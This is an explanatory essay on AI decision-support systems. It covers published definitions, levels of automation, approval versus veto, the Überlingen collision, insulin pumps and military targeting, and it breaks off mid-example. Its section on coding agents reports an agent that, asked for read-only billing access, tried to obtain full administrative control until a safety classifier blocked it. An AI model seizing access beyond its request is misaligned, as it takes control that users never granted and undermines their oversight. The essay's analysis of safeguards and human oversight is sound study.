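# AI decision-support systems: what the term means and why the human power to reject matters

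## What is an AI decision-support system?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to give a person information, a forecast or a recommendation, but leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, armed forces use them to find and rank possible targets, and public agencies use them to score people for risk. The term excludes autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, and automated decisions, which take effect without meaningful human involvement. The decision-maker is the person who receives the output and has authority to act on it or not. A common shorthand is that the system proposes a solution and the decision-maker accepts or rejects it, which describes some of these systems well but hardly fits others.

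### A sepsis alert, from data to drug

A hypothetical but typical hospital program monitors patients for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every few minutes, it reads each patient's temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and latest blood tests from their record. A model, which is a mathematical function whose settings the developers fitted to the records of past patients, turns those measurements into a single score between 0 and 1. When the score passes a threshold that someone at the hospital has chosen, say 0.6, a message appears on the doctor's screen: "Possible sepsis, probability 0.64. Consider blood cultures and a broad-spectrum antibiotic."

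At this point nothing has happened to the patient. The doctor goes to the bedside. She may agree and sign the order. She may agree about the sepsis but change the drug, because the patient once reacted badly to penicillin. Or she may decide that a racing heart two hours after surgery has a more ordinary explanation, and dismiss the alert. The software's output affects the patient only once she has signed an order, the pharmacy has received it and a nurse has started the drip.

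Long before the alert, the developers had also decided which past cases to count as sepsis, and the hospital had decided how high to set the threshold. The patient in the next bed scored 0.58, which was too low to trigger an alert, so the doctor never saw that score and made no decision about it.

### From hand-written rules to language models

*Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Cabrera, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) traces decision support to papers from the early 1970s by J. D. Little and by G. A. Gorry and M. S. Scott Morton. Gorry and Scott Morton's 1971 paper on management information systems classified decisions by their level, from day-to-day operations to strategy, and by how far they followed a known procedure. Reordering stock is a structured decision because a computer can make it alone by applying a formula. Planning a research programme is unstructured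 because nobody can write down in advance what the right answer would look like. Semi-structured decisions lie in between, where a computer can work out part of the problem and a manager has to judge the rest. Decision support meant using computers to help managers with semi-structured and unstructured decisions, which computers could not fully handle on their own.

In the same decade, Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford applied the idea to medicine with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. MYCIN was an expert system, which Cabrera and colleagues describe as having a store of facts and rules drawn from specialists, an inference engine that picks out the rules that apply, and an interface for questions and answers. MYCIN had several hundred rules, including roughly this one: if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally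 sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask to see the rules that had produced it. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

Cabrera and colleagues point out that an expert system has no adequate answer to a case its rules do not cover. Adding more rules helps only up to a point. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, mentions the complaint that the rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain once they had too many rules.

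Developers have since moved from writing rules to training models. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe early military systems as intricate decision trees to which designers kept adding specialist knowledge, and newer ones as models that learn patterns from large amounts of data. The ICRC gives the example of a system that has no written definition of a missile and identifies one by how closely it matches objects labelled "missile" in its training data. The newest addition is the large language model, which vendors advertise for drafting briefings and reports and for explaining a changing situation in plain prose.

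The change from written rules to learned models matters to the person reading the output because a learned model gives her no rule to examine. A doctor using MYCIN could read a rule and disagree with it, but the doctor with 0.64 on her screen has only that number and perhaps a list of the readings that affected it most. Holland Michel also contrasts the two kinds of tool by their consistency. He says that rule-based tools, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always return the same output for the same input, while learned tools may return different outputs for the same or similar inputs. His description of learned tools fits language models, which usually choose their words with an element of chance, but it is too strong as a general claim because a trained classifier with fixed settings will normally give the same patient record the same score every time.

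Learned models also weaken the original reason for keeping a manager involved. Gorry and Scott Morton left to people the part of the problem that nobody could reduce to a procedure. A model trained on enough past diagnoses will score that part too. If the doctor still decides, it is more because the hospital or patient wants a person to decide, or the law requires it, than because the software has nothing to offer.

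### The published definitions

Much of the recent effort to define these systems comes from the debate about their use in war. In observations at the front of the Holland Michel report, the ICRC describes decision-support systems as computerised tools whose outputs (analyses, recommendations and predictions) inform human decision-making. In the report itself, Holland Michel describes them as tools designed to help people make complex decisions, either by presenting relevant information or by proposing options for reaching a goal. He adds that they do not "make" decisions, though they often influence them heavily. A later ICRC event notice, *AI in Military Decision Making*, includes this influence in its description of systems that "can inform, and significantly influence" decisions on the use of force.

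The ICRC also worked with the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian and human rights law, on a report that grew out of two expert workshops. Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) names Anna Rosalie Greipl as its drafter. A few months later, in a 2024 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Zhou and Greipl defined the systems much as the ICRC had, by the analyses, recommendations and predictions they give people facing complex decisions, such as whom or what to attack, and where, when and how. They also observed that such systems can highlight certain data points, and prioritise and select features, without human intervention, which the accept-or-reject shorthand does not account for.

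*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines decision-support systems as computerised tools that provide information to assist decision-making, and AI-DSS as the subset that uses contemporary AI methods. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, uses Elena Susnea's 2012 definition, which describes a model-based set of procedures for processing data and judgements to assist decision-makers at different levels of command with semi-structured and unstructured tasks. The terms "semi-structured" and "unstructured" come from Gorry and Scott Morton. "Model-based set of procedures" is Little's phrase from 1970, though Little referred to a manager rather than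 to levels of command. Wood and colleagues give the shortest definition, model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers.

| Source | What the system is | Outputs it covers | Which software counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, own observations | Computerised tools whose outputs inform human decisions | Analyses, recommendations, predictions | Covers rule-based and learned systems, with most concern about the learned ones |
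| ICRC, Holland Michel's text | Tools designed to help people make complex decisions | Relevant information, or options for reaching a goal | The same |
| Zhou and Greipl | Computerised tools that aid people in complex decisions | Analyses, recommendations, predictions | Mainly machine learning |
| Blanchard and Bruun | Computerised tools that provide information to assist decisions | Description, prediction or recommendation; one is enough | Contemporary methods such as machine learning and language models |
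| Nadibaidze and colleagues | Model-based procedures that assist decision-makers with semi-structured and unstructured tasks | Description, prediction, prescription | Learning systems only |
| Wood and colleagues | Model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers | No fixed list; their cases run from intelligence summaries to target nominations | Systems that learn from data |

The definitions agree closely on the role of these systems, but less on which technologies count. Nadibaidze and colleagues leave out the automated tools that armies have used for decades. Blanchard and Bruun count rule-based expert systems as decision support, but keep the label AI-DSS for newer methods. Under both definitions, MYCIN is not an AI-DSS, although its builders and everyone else at the time considered it artificial intelligence. Excluding older systems makes sense for studying how machine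 learning affects warfare, but less sense for studying refusal. A doctor can accept a rule-based warning as thoughtlessly as one from a machine-learning system, and she has the same authority to overrule either. The difference is in how well she can check the advice first.

### Descriptive, predictive and prescriptive output

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems into three types by what they do, a useful distinction that is not apparent from the table's column of outputs. Blanchard and Bruun use nearly the same division. Both publications cite the joint ICRC and Geneva Academy report for it.

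Descriptive output is information about the current situation. For example, the sepsis program might show that a patient's lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, has risen from 1.8 to 3.1 millimoles per litre since the morning. A map of enemy positions and a list of this month's unsigned benefit claims are also descriptive. Predictive output is an estimate of what is likely to happen, such as "this patient has a 30 per cent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours" or "the enemy column will probably reach the bridge by night". Prescriptive output is a recommended action, such as "start this antibiotic", "send a caseworker to this address" or "strike with artillery".

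One system may do any or all of these. Blanchard and Bruun describe them as "not cumulative functions", so a tool that only draws a map is as much a decision-support system as one that proposes an attack. In practice, systems often combine them. In the ICRC's example of this trend, an older tool would only classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A newer one might report, with 85 per cent confidence, that it is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and add that the best course is to strike it with long-range artillery. That message combines a description with a probability attached ("enemy battle tank"), a forecast about what the crew will do ("poses a threat"), and a recommendation that depends on both (the artillery strike), so an officer who wants to disagree has to work out which part is wrong.

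The ICRC urges particular caution with tools that recommend or predict, as do Zhou and Greipl. This caution is justified because a recommendation reflects somebody's view of what is worth achieving and what may be sacrificed for it, and forecasting what a person will do means judging them by how similar people behaved in the past. Descriptions can also do harm, because how much any output decides depends on what the people using it have already agreed to do with it. If the rules of a mission allow fire on any armoured fighting vehicle in a given area, labelling an object "armoured fighting vehicle" largely settles whether to fire on it, even without a recommendation.

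### Where "accept or reject" fits, and where it does not

A prescriptive output fits the shorthand. The sepsis program recommends an antibiotic, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. She can see a definite proposal and can tell what rejecting it would mean.

A forecast fits the shorthand less well. The doctor can disbelieve the 30 per cent figure, but she has no button for rejecting it, and disbelieving it does not settle what she should do next. She may also accept the figure and still withhold antibiotics, because they carry risks of their own. The shorthand wrongly treats agreeing with a prediction and acting on it as a single step.

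The shorthand of accepting or rejecting sounds odd for a map, because an officer reads a map, trusts some parts more than others, and plans with it in mind. If a village is missing from the map, he will plan as though it did not exist, without ever having approved the omission.

Filters are the hardest case. Suppose an intelligence office receives 4,000 reports overnight and a program puts forty of them in front of the analyst. She can reject any of the forty, but she can't reject the program's judgement on the other 3,960 because she doesn't know what they contained. The patient with a score of 0.58 was in the same position. Filtering is one of the main things these systems do. Blanchard and Bruun describe the role of AI-DSS in targeting as organising, filtering and presenting the information on which people will judge an attack, and they note that a tool for ranking targets affects which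 possible targets its user sees at all. Yet they also write that harm follows from a false output only if a person both accepts it as true and acts on it. That holds for a false alarm, where a person has to do something before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't fit an omission well. If the program drops the one report that mentions families sheltering in a building, the analyst never learns about them, though she has accepted nothing false in any ordinary sense.

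The analyst could still reject the filter as a whole, or check it, by widening it, switching it off for an hour, or reading fifty discarded reports chosen at random. The ICRC suggests something similar when it asks for systems whose output users can check against another source of information. These powers are worth having, but they apply to the tool in general, and someone has to use them before knowing that anything is missing. They do not let the analyst consider and reject a particular piece of advice, as the doctor can with a proposed antibiotic.

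Recommendations also filter what a commander considers. A planning tool that offers three courses of action has discarded the others, and a commander who weighs the three carefully may never think of a fourth. Holland Michel adds that as a single system takes over steps people used to carry out one by one (finding the object, identifying it, estimating the damage, choosing the weapon), the person at the end may only be able to approve or reject a finished plan, based on whether they trust the system. The shorthand treats this situation as the normal case, but Holland Michel sees it as a sign that human judgement has already lost most of its scope. Someone who can only accept or reject a plan has less say than someone who can ask how it came about and change part of it.

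The narrow definition of a decision-support system is therefore one that "proposes a solution that a human can accept or reject". This definition describes prescriptive systems, and it fits the simplest of them best.

### The conditions most definitions share

A broader reading must also cover the map and the filter. None of the published definitions gives a full test, but together they imply three conditions: the output goes to a person, that person has authority over the decision, and nothing follows from the output until that person acts.

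Almost every definition includes a phrase about informing or assisting human decision-makers, so the output must go to a person. This requirement excludes a sensor reading that passes straight from one machine to another. It is harder to apply to the networks that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, in which several connected systems work at different stages of a decision and a person may see only the final output. The inner systems do not meet the requirement individually, because their output goes to other software, but the chain as a whole does if someone with authority receives the final output. How much of the chain that person can see then matters a good deal.

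Authority means being allowed to make the decision, and the person who has it may not be the one looking at the screen. A nurse who sees the sepsis alert but may not prescribe is not the decision-maker. Ride-hailing apps fail this condition when they dispatch cars, although Holland Michel lists them with shopping recommendations and route planners as everyday examples. They have replaced the human dispatchers who used to decide which car to send to each customer. If the app sends the car, no person is left to make that decision. The driver can often decline a trip, but that is a decision about the driver's own work. By the conditions above, the dispatching is automated, and the app supports at most the driver's choice.

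The requirement that nothing happens without the person's act is what separates support from automation most sharply. Holland Michel states it when he says that the systems do not make decisions, and Blanchard and Bruun do so when they write that users interpret the outputs, act on them and make the particular targeting decision themselves. A sepsis program that placed the drug order on its own would fail the test, whatever its manufacturer called it. (A program that places the order unless the doctor cancels it within ten minutes is a harder case, and the difference between approving and vetoing needs separate treatment.)

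Cabrera and colleagues describe decision-support systems differently from the other sources. They say that a person or another computer may use such a system, and that designers may program it either to recommend or to decide on its own, though recommendation is the more common use. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which defines decision support as a system under the control of its decision-makers and has a separate category, automated decision-making systems, for software that decides without human intervention. Under their own table, a program that decides alone would be an automated decision-making system. They also regard decision-support systems as ordinary software that in general contains no AI, which fits the office tools of the 1980s better than any system in the military reports.

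If we set aside Cabrera and colleagues' exception, a workable definition of an AI-DSS is software that uses AI methods and whose output informs a human decision but does not carry it out. The definition does not depend on how well the person decides. The software qualifies whether the doctor using it has four seconds and no access to the patient's chart, or an hour and a colleague to consult.

### Does "support" assume too much?

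Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang use the term AI DSS because it is the common term, but they warn that words like "support", "aid" and "assist" imply that the software gives people useful information and strengthens their control over the decision, before anyone has checked whether it does. They see many cases in which these systems appear to weaken the human role. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

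In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze raises the same question using reports about Gospel and Lavender, two systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. They may have started out as databases for intelligence analysts, but she writes that in practice they appear to have been used to validate targets. Some accounts describe people approving targets within seconds. If those accounts are right, the person was present and had the final say but got little real support from the system.

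This objection only slightly weakens the definitions. A sleeping pill that leaves the patient awake is still a sleeping pill, because it is named for its purpose. Most of the published definitions also describe a purpose. Holland Michel writes of tools *designed* to aid decisions. Even the most hopeful wording, Cabrera and colleagues' reference to improving the effectiveness of the outcome, describes an aim and leaves open whether the system achieves it. The ICRC's verb, "inform", implies less success than "support", but it still implies some, since a false output misinforms.

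The objection does apply to what people infer from the name. Nadibaidze points to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where decision-support systems are not a formal topic because, in theory, a human makes the targeting decision. The label keeps these systems off the agenda because of a human role that nobody has checked. A diplomat or a hospital manager can use a definition by role to learn what a person is supposed to do, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence of what that person actually does.

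### Is the category too broad to be useful?

Wood and colleagues make a broader criticism, of the term "AI" itself. They go through the systems that militaries use or may soon use in decision support, weapons, logistics and office work, and list the problems of each. Because these problems differ, a criticism that is sound for one system may not apply to another at all, and a debate about "military AI" will keep conflating the two. They conclude that researchers and lawmakers should avoid the umbrella term as far as possible and name the particular kind of system they mean.

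They keep AI-DSS as a heading, but their own examples show that the same argument applies to the systems under it. Clearview AI sells face recognition and claims a collection of ten billion images. Its use raises concerns about false matches and about errors that affect some groups more than others. Primer sells software that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted speech. Appearance is hardly relevant there, but dialect is, because a model may flag a harmless but unfamiliar local expression as suspicious. Palantir's MetaConstellation pools data from satellites, radar and social media and can send its users warnings, so there is also a question of whether its screens encourage people to trust it too readily. GAMECHANGER, a language-model application for searching US Department of Defense policies, raises few of these concerns because it mostly retrieves documents and generates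 little text. Wood and colleagues classify it under bureaucracy. Holland Michel's definition requires only that a tool present information relevant to a decision, so GAMECHANGER would count as decision support too.

The category is too wide for some purposes. Nobody can say how accurate decision-support systems are in general, just as nobody can say how accurate instruments are. An accuracy standard for a sepsis alert would have to specify how many cases the program may miss and how many false alarms a ward can tolerate, but those limits wouldn't help anyone judge a translation of a radio call. Wood and colleagues are right about this, and general claims that AI decision support is reliable or biased are probably not useful.

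Other questions concern the relation between the output and the person who receives it, and these apply across fields. Wood and colleagues raise several about decision support as a whole, including how a presentation frames a choice, the limits of human attention, and automation bias. They also remark in a footnote that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake, equally badly, and that the stakes differ because of what people do with the output. This supports their call for specificity, but it suggests that people should specify the decision as much as the technology. The ICRC's demand that users be able to understand and challenge an output, and have time to do so, makes sense in both a hospital ward and a command post, even if the time needed is very different.

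Naming particular systems is also difficult. Many military systems are secret or only partly public, and Wood and colleagues say they had to rely on educated guesswork for some of them. A single product may contain a dozen models, and its maker can replace any of them without changing the product's name. If outsiders may criticise only what they can specify, they will often have to keep quiet. They may never learn which model ranked a target, but they can still ask who saw the ranking and whether that person was able to refuse it.

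## When does advice become automatic control?

Suppose the hospital changes its sepsis program so that the program orders the antibiotic itself unless the doctor cancels the order within ten minutes. The doctor sees the same score and recommended drug as before, and she can still refuse. But if she is in the operating theatre with another patient for those ten minutes, a nurse will now start the drip, whereas before nothing would have happened.

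Engineers faced the choice between advice and automatic control early, in remotely controlled machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how operators control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that work changes with the degree of automation. They listed ten levels, from the person doing nearly everything to the computer doing nearly everything. Most people now cite the revised list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The revised list has no separate entry for a person who does nothing, but its descriptions of the levels make clear what would happen in that case.

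| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
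| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer acts |

The accept-or-reject design falls at levels 4 and 5. At level 4 the computer only suggests, so a doctor who agrees still has to write the order herself. At level 5 she presses a button and the computer sends the order. Refusing takes her no effort at either level, but agreeing is much easier at level 5.

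### Approval mode and veto mode

At both level 5 and level 6, the computer proposes one action and a person can stop it. In approval mode (level 5), the system acts only if a person accepts the proposal, whereas in veto mode (level 6), it acts unless a person stops it in time.

Whether approval mode or veto mode is better depends on the relative harm of two mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the doctor misses some proposals but judges the rest correctly. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are right, *M* the harm from omitting a right action, and *W* the harm from carrying out a wrong one. In approval mode, each proposal she misses causes an average harm of *pM*, because right actions don't happen. In veto mode, the average harm is (1 − *p*)*W*, because wrong actions do happen. Veto mode therefore does less harm when *W*/*M* is smaller than *p*/(1 − *p*). If 95 per cent of proposals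 are right, the threshold is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so veto mode is the better default unless carrying out a wrong action is more than 19 times as harmful as omitting a right one.

An unnecessary dose of antibiotic is probably not nineteen times as bad as untreated sepsis, but an artillery strike on a misidentified house may well be more than nineteen times as bad as a missed chance to hit a vehicle. The time available to decide also matters. Some air-defence weapons, including the American Patriot, have an automatic setting because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds. The calculation also assumes that the doctor is equally attentive in both modes. She may watch less closely once she knows that the program will act anyway, or click through approvals without reading them because the work stops until she does.

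People often describe the two arrangements as a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". A person in the loop has to act before the process can finish, while a person on the loop supervises, and can intervene in, a process that will finish without her. The terms are useful but imprecise, and some people use "in the loop" for any arrangement that involves a person.

If an advisory system is one whose output has no effect until a person acts, the boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. One could object that a doctor with ten minutes to cancel an order can still reject it, and that this power is what matters. If she has enough time and is certain to see the message, she does have nearly the same control as if the order needed her approval. The 1978 wording of level 6 had the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop it, which is a much easier job than acting within the "restricted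 time" of the 2000 version. But even with a long window, the hospital's log looks the same whether the doctor agreed with the order or missed it, so nobody can later tell whether she made a decision.

### Four stages of automation

The ten levels mostly cover choosing an action and carrying it out. They barely cover the work that comes before, such as the map and the filter, which fit badly with "accept or reject". Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level of automation. Descriptive output comes from the first two stages, predictive output from the second, and prescriptive output from the third.

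The original sepsis program completes the first three stages without any work from the staff, but it is advisory because the fourth stage is manual. A thermostat is far simpler, since it measures one temperature and applies one rule, but it is automatic because it also turns on the heating. Whether a system is advisory therefore does not depend on how sophisticated it is or how much human labour it replaces.

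Automating the work that leads up to a decision affects how well the person can decide. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They proposed that designers judge the automation of each stage first by its effects on the operator's workload, understanding of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then by how reliable it is and how serious its errors would be. A doctor who reads the charts herself notices things on the way to a diagnosis. If a program reads them for her, she can still refuse the antibiotic it recommends, but she has less information to base that decision on.

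### One glucose reading, two insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Many wear a sensor that sends a glucose reading to a phone or an insulin pump every five minutes. A bolus calculator uses that reading to propose a bolus, a single dose taken for a meal or to correct a high reading.

Suppose a woman with diabetes is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. Her sensor shows a glucose level of 11.0 millimoles per litre, and her target is 6.0. Her doctor has worked out that one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers her glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre. She also has 1.5 units still active from an earlier dose. Her insulin calculator adds 60/10 = 6 units for the meal and (11.0 − 6.0)/2.5 = 2 units for the high reading, subtracts the 1.5, and proposes 6.5 units. She takes 5 because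 she plans to cycle after lunch, which also lowers glucose, and the formula doesn't account for exercise.

If she injects the dose with a pen, the calculator works at level 4. If the calculator is part of her pump and she presses a button to start delivery, it works at level 5. (Like MYCIN, a fixed formula such as this one is not an AI-DSS under the narrower definitions.)

An automated insulin delivery system takes the same readings and adjusts the insulin itself. Control-IQ, a widely used system from Tandem, forecasts her glucose half an hour ahead. It stops the pump's background flow if the forecast is below 3.9, and can give a correction dose, up to once an hour, if the forecast is above 10. The pump shows her what it has done, and she can switch the automation off, but she can't veto each adjustment beforehand, which puts the system at level 7. Requiring her approval for each adjustment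 would defeat the purpose, because much of the benefit comes at night, when the sensor sends 96 readings during eight hours of sleep.

Now suppose the sensor is wrong, and her glucose before lunch is really 6.0. The calculator's 6.5 units are then 2 too many, enough by its own arithmetic to lower her glucose to about 1.0, which is life-threatening. She may catch the error if she doubts the reading because she feels fine, and tests a drop of blood. An automated system with the same false reading could add insulin without anyone considering it. Its designers rely on other protections, such as limits on each dose and the chance that later readings will be right. But if she forgets a correction dose, the automated system will start to bring her glucose down anyway, which the calculator can't do.

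Most automated insulin systems on sale still need users to enter their meals and confirm the dose, using a calculator much like the one above. The same pump therefore recommends doses at mealtimes but adjusts insulin automatically overnight. Whether it is a decision-support system depends on which function is being discussed.

### Collision-avoidance advisories and Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to detect when one is about to come too close. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". In the standard version, a pilot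 then flies the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS is at level 4 because it suggests one option and doesn't carry it out, but airlines train pilots to start responding within about five seconds.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying mostly Russian schoolchildren to Spain and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The only controller at his post in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS had advised a climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, whose screen did not show TCAS advisories, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended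 and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, and could reject one only by following the other. German accident investigators listed the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory among the immediate causes, but they also found the international rules and the operators' instructions incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of their advisory. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots are to follow the advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise.

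The rule makes sense because TCAS coordinates the advice it gives to the two aircraft. "Climb" is safe advice if the other aircraft descends, so a pilot who follows his own judgement instead, however good, can make the other crew's advice unsafe. In most other uses of decision support, refusing bad advice improves the outcome, and refusing good advice harms only the case at hand.

TCAS meets the condition that separates decision support from automation, because the aircraft does not act on an advisory until the pilot moves the controls. However, the pilot may depart from an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and has no general permission to weigh it against other considerations. So TCAS is advisory in its mechanism but close to a command in practice. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot function that flies the same advisory itself unless the pilot disconnects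 it.

### AI agents that ask permission

A coding agent is a program built around a language model that writes and runs software on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, in the original default setting of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, the user had to approve every file change and every operating system command. This is level 5 because the agent proposes a command, which runs only after a person with authority over the computer sees it and agrees. At this setting, Claude Code meets the conditions for an AI-DSS. A user can also turn the approval prompts off. The agent then runs commands without asking and is no longer an AI-DSS, even though the model and the screen stay the same.

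Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had also written a standing permission for some type of command. Many of these permissions let the agent run any Python or Node program, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent to permitting everything. People with such a permission may still see prompts for other commands and believe they are approving what the agent does.

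The company published these figures about its own product to justify showing fewer prompts. The 97 per cent approval rate also doesn't show that people approve carelessly, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for a piece of work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. So people do refuse this software when it gives them enough to disagree with, and a single command in the middle of a job gives them much less than a plan does.

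On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar range of settings. It must ask before certain actions, such as working outside a restricted area of the computer, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. OpenAI's own staff use a mode that approves some of these requests automatically.

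Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than asking, and cites a test in which the classifier stopped 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands while human testers stopped 13.6 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but notes that the classifier still let 11 per cent through. If Anthropic is right, auto mode may be the better choice for many users, but it is still automatic control because another piece of software checks each action instead of a person. A system's safety is a separate matter from whether it is advisory, as the insulin pump also shows.

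Some users stop approving each action but still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent proceed without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. They had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Interrupting an agent does not undo what it has already done, and it may delete a file before anyone reacts.

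With agents, it can also be unclear how much a single decision covers. A user who approves a plan and then lets the agent run has accepted a proposal. If the plan settles everything important, the commands that follow can be described as mere execution, like the movements of a pump's motor after someone confirms a dose. But the more the agent has to choose for itself after the plan, the less of its work the approval covers. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action. Had it gone through, the user's request could hardly have counted as approval, because it described much more limited access.

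### Does a single scale misdescribe joint work?

The ten levels divide a fixed amount of control between one person and one computer, so any control the computer gains is control the person loses. Anti-lock brakes don't fit this scheme, because they help the driver steer by releasing and reapplying the brakes faster than any driver could. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that it abandon levels of autonomy. Sheridan himself had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected.

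The engineer David Kaber also criticised the stages, arguing that models based on how a person processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that this leaves a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and observations of real work. They want models that also account for teamwork and trust.

Christopher Wickens, who helped write the 2000 model, replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of these concerns about its use in design. He defends the model by pointing to a trade-off. As the degree of automation rises, counting both levels and stages, routine performance tends to improve and workload tends to fall, but people cope worse when the automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of eighteen experiments,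 co-written by Wickens, found this pattern, and the losses were sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Designers can use that result even if the levels don't capture everything about a job.

The distinction between approval and veto also withstands the criticism, because it depends only on what happens, for a particular function, if the person does nothing, and that doesn't require a ten-point scale. But the Überlingen collision supports Kaber's criticism. Both aircraft had a level 4 system, and one crew obeyed it while the other did not. The scale doesn't account for the controller, who was a second adviser to one of the crews, or for the manual that ranked his instructions above the machine's. Predicting what the Tupolev's crew would do required knowing about both.

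## How does decision support differ from an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. A 2024 report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy distinguishes decision support from such weapons in two ways. Decision support can be used at many points in the process that leads to an attack, while an autonomous weapon acts at the end of it. With decision support, a person also still selects the target and applies the force.

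Blanchard and Bruun compare when decision support and autonomous weapons are used in the targeting cycle, the sequence that takes armed forces from their aims to an attack and its results. In their condensed version, commanders set the goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and someone assesses whether it worked. Autonomous weapons operate only while forces carry out the mission. Decision support can be used throughout, although its use in setting goals is probably still mostly an aspiration. A program may nominate a man as a target because his daily movements resemble those of other suspects, suggest a munition for destroying a bridge, track a vehicle, or estimate the damage after an attack.

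Timing can't settle a doubtful case, though, because a program that advises a gunner one second before he fires is still only advising him. The better test is the other difference Blanchard and Bruun describe, which is whether the system executes a targeting decision or informs one. Even an autonomous weapon executes a decision that people made. People who release a radar-hunting drone have decided to attack enemy radars in a certain area on a certain day, but they have not decided which radar to attack and may not know how many there are.

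### One false identification in two systems

Suppose an image-recognition model labels a farmer's lorry, loaded with irrigation pipes, as a rocket launcher, with 91 per cent confidence.

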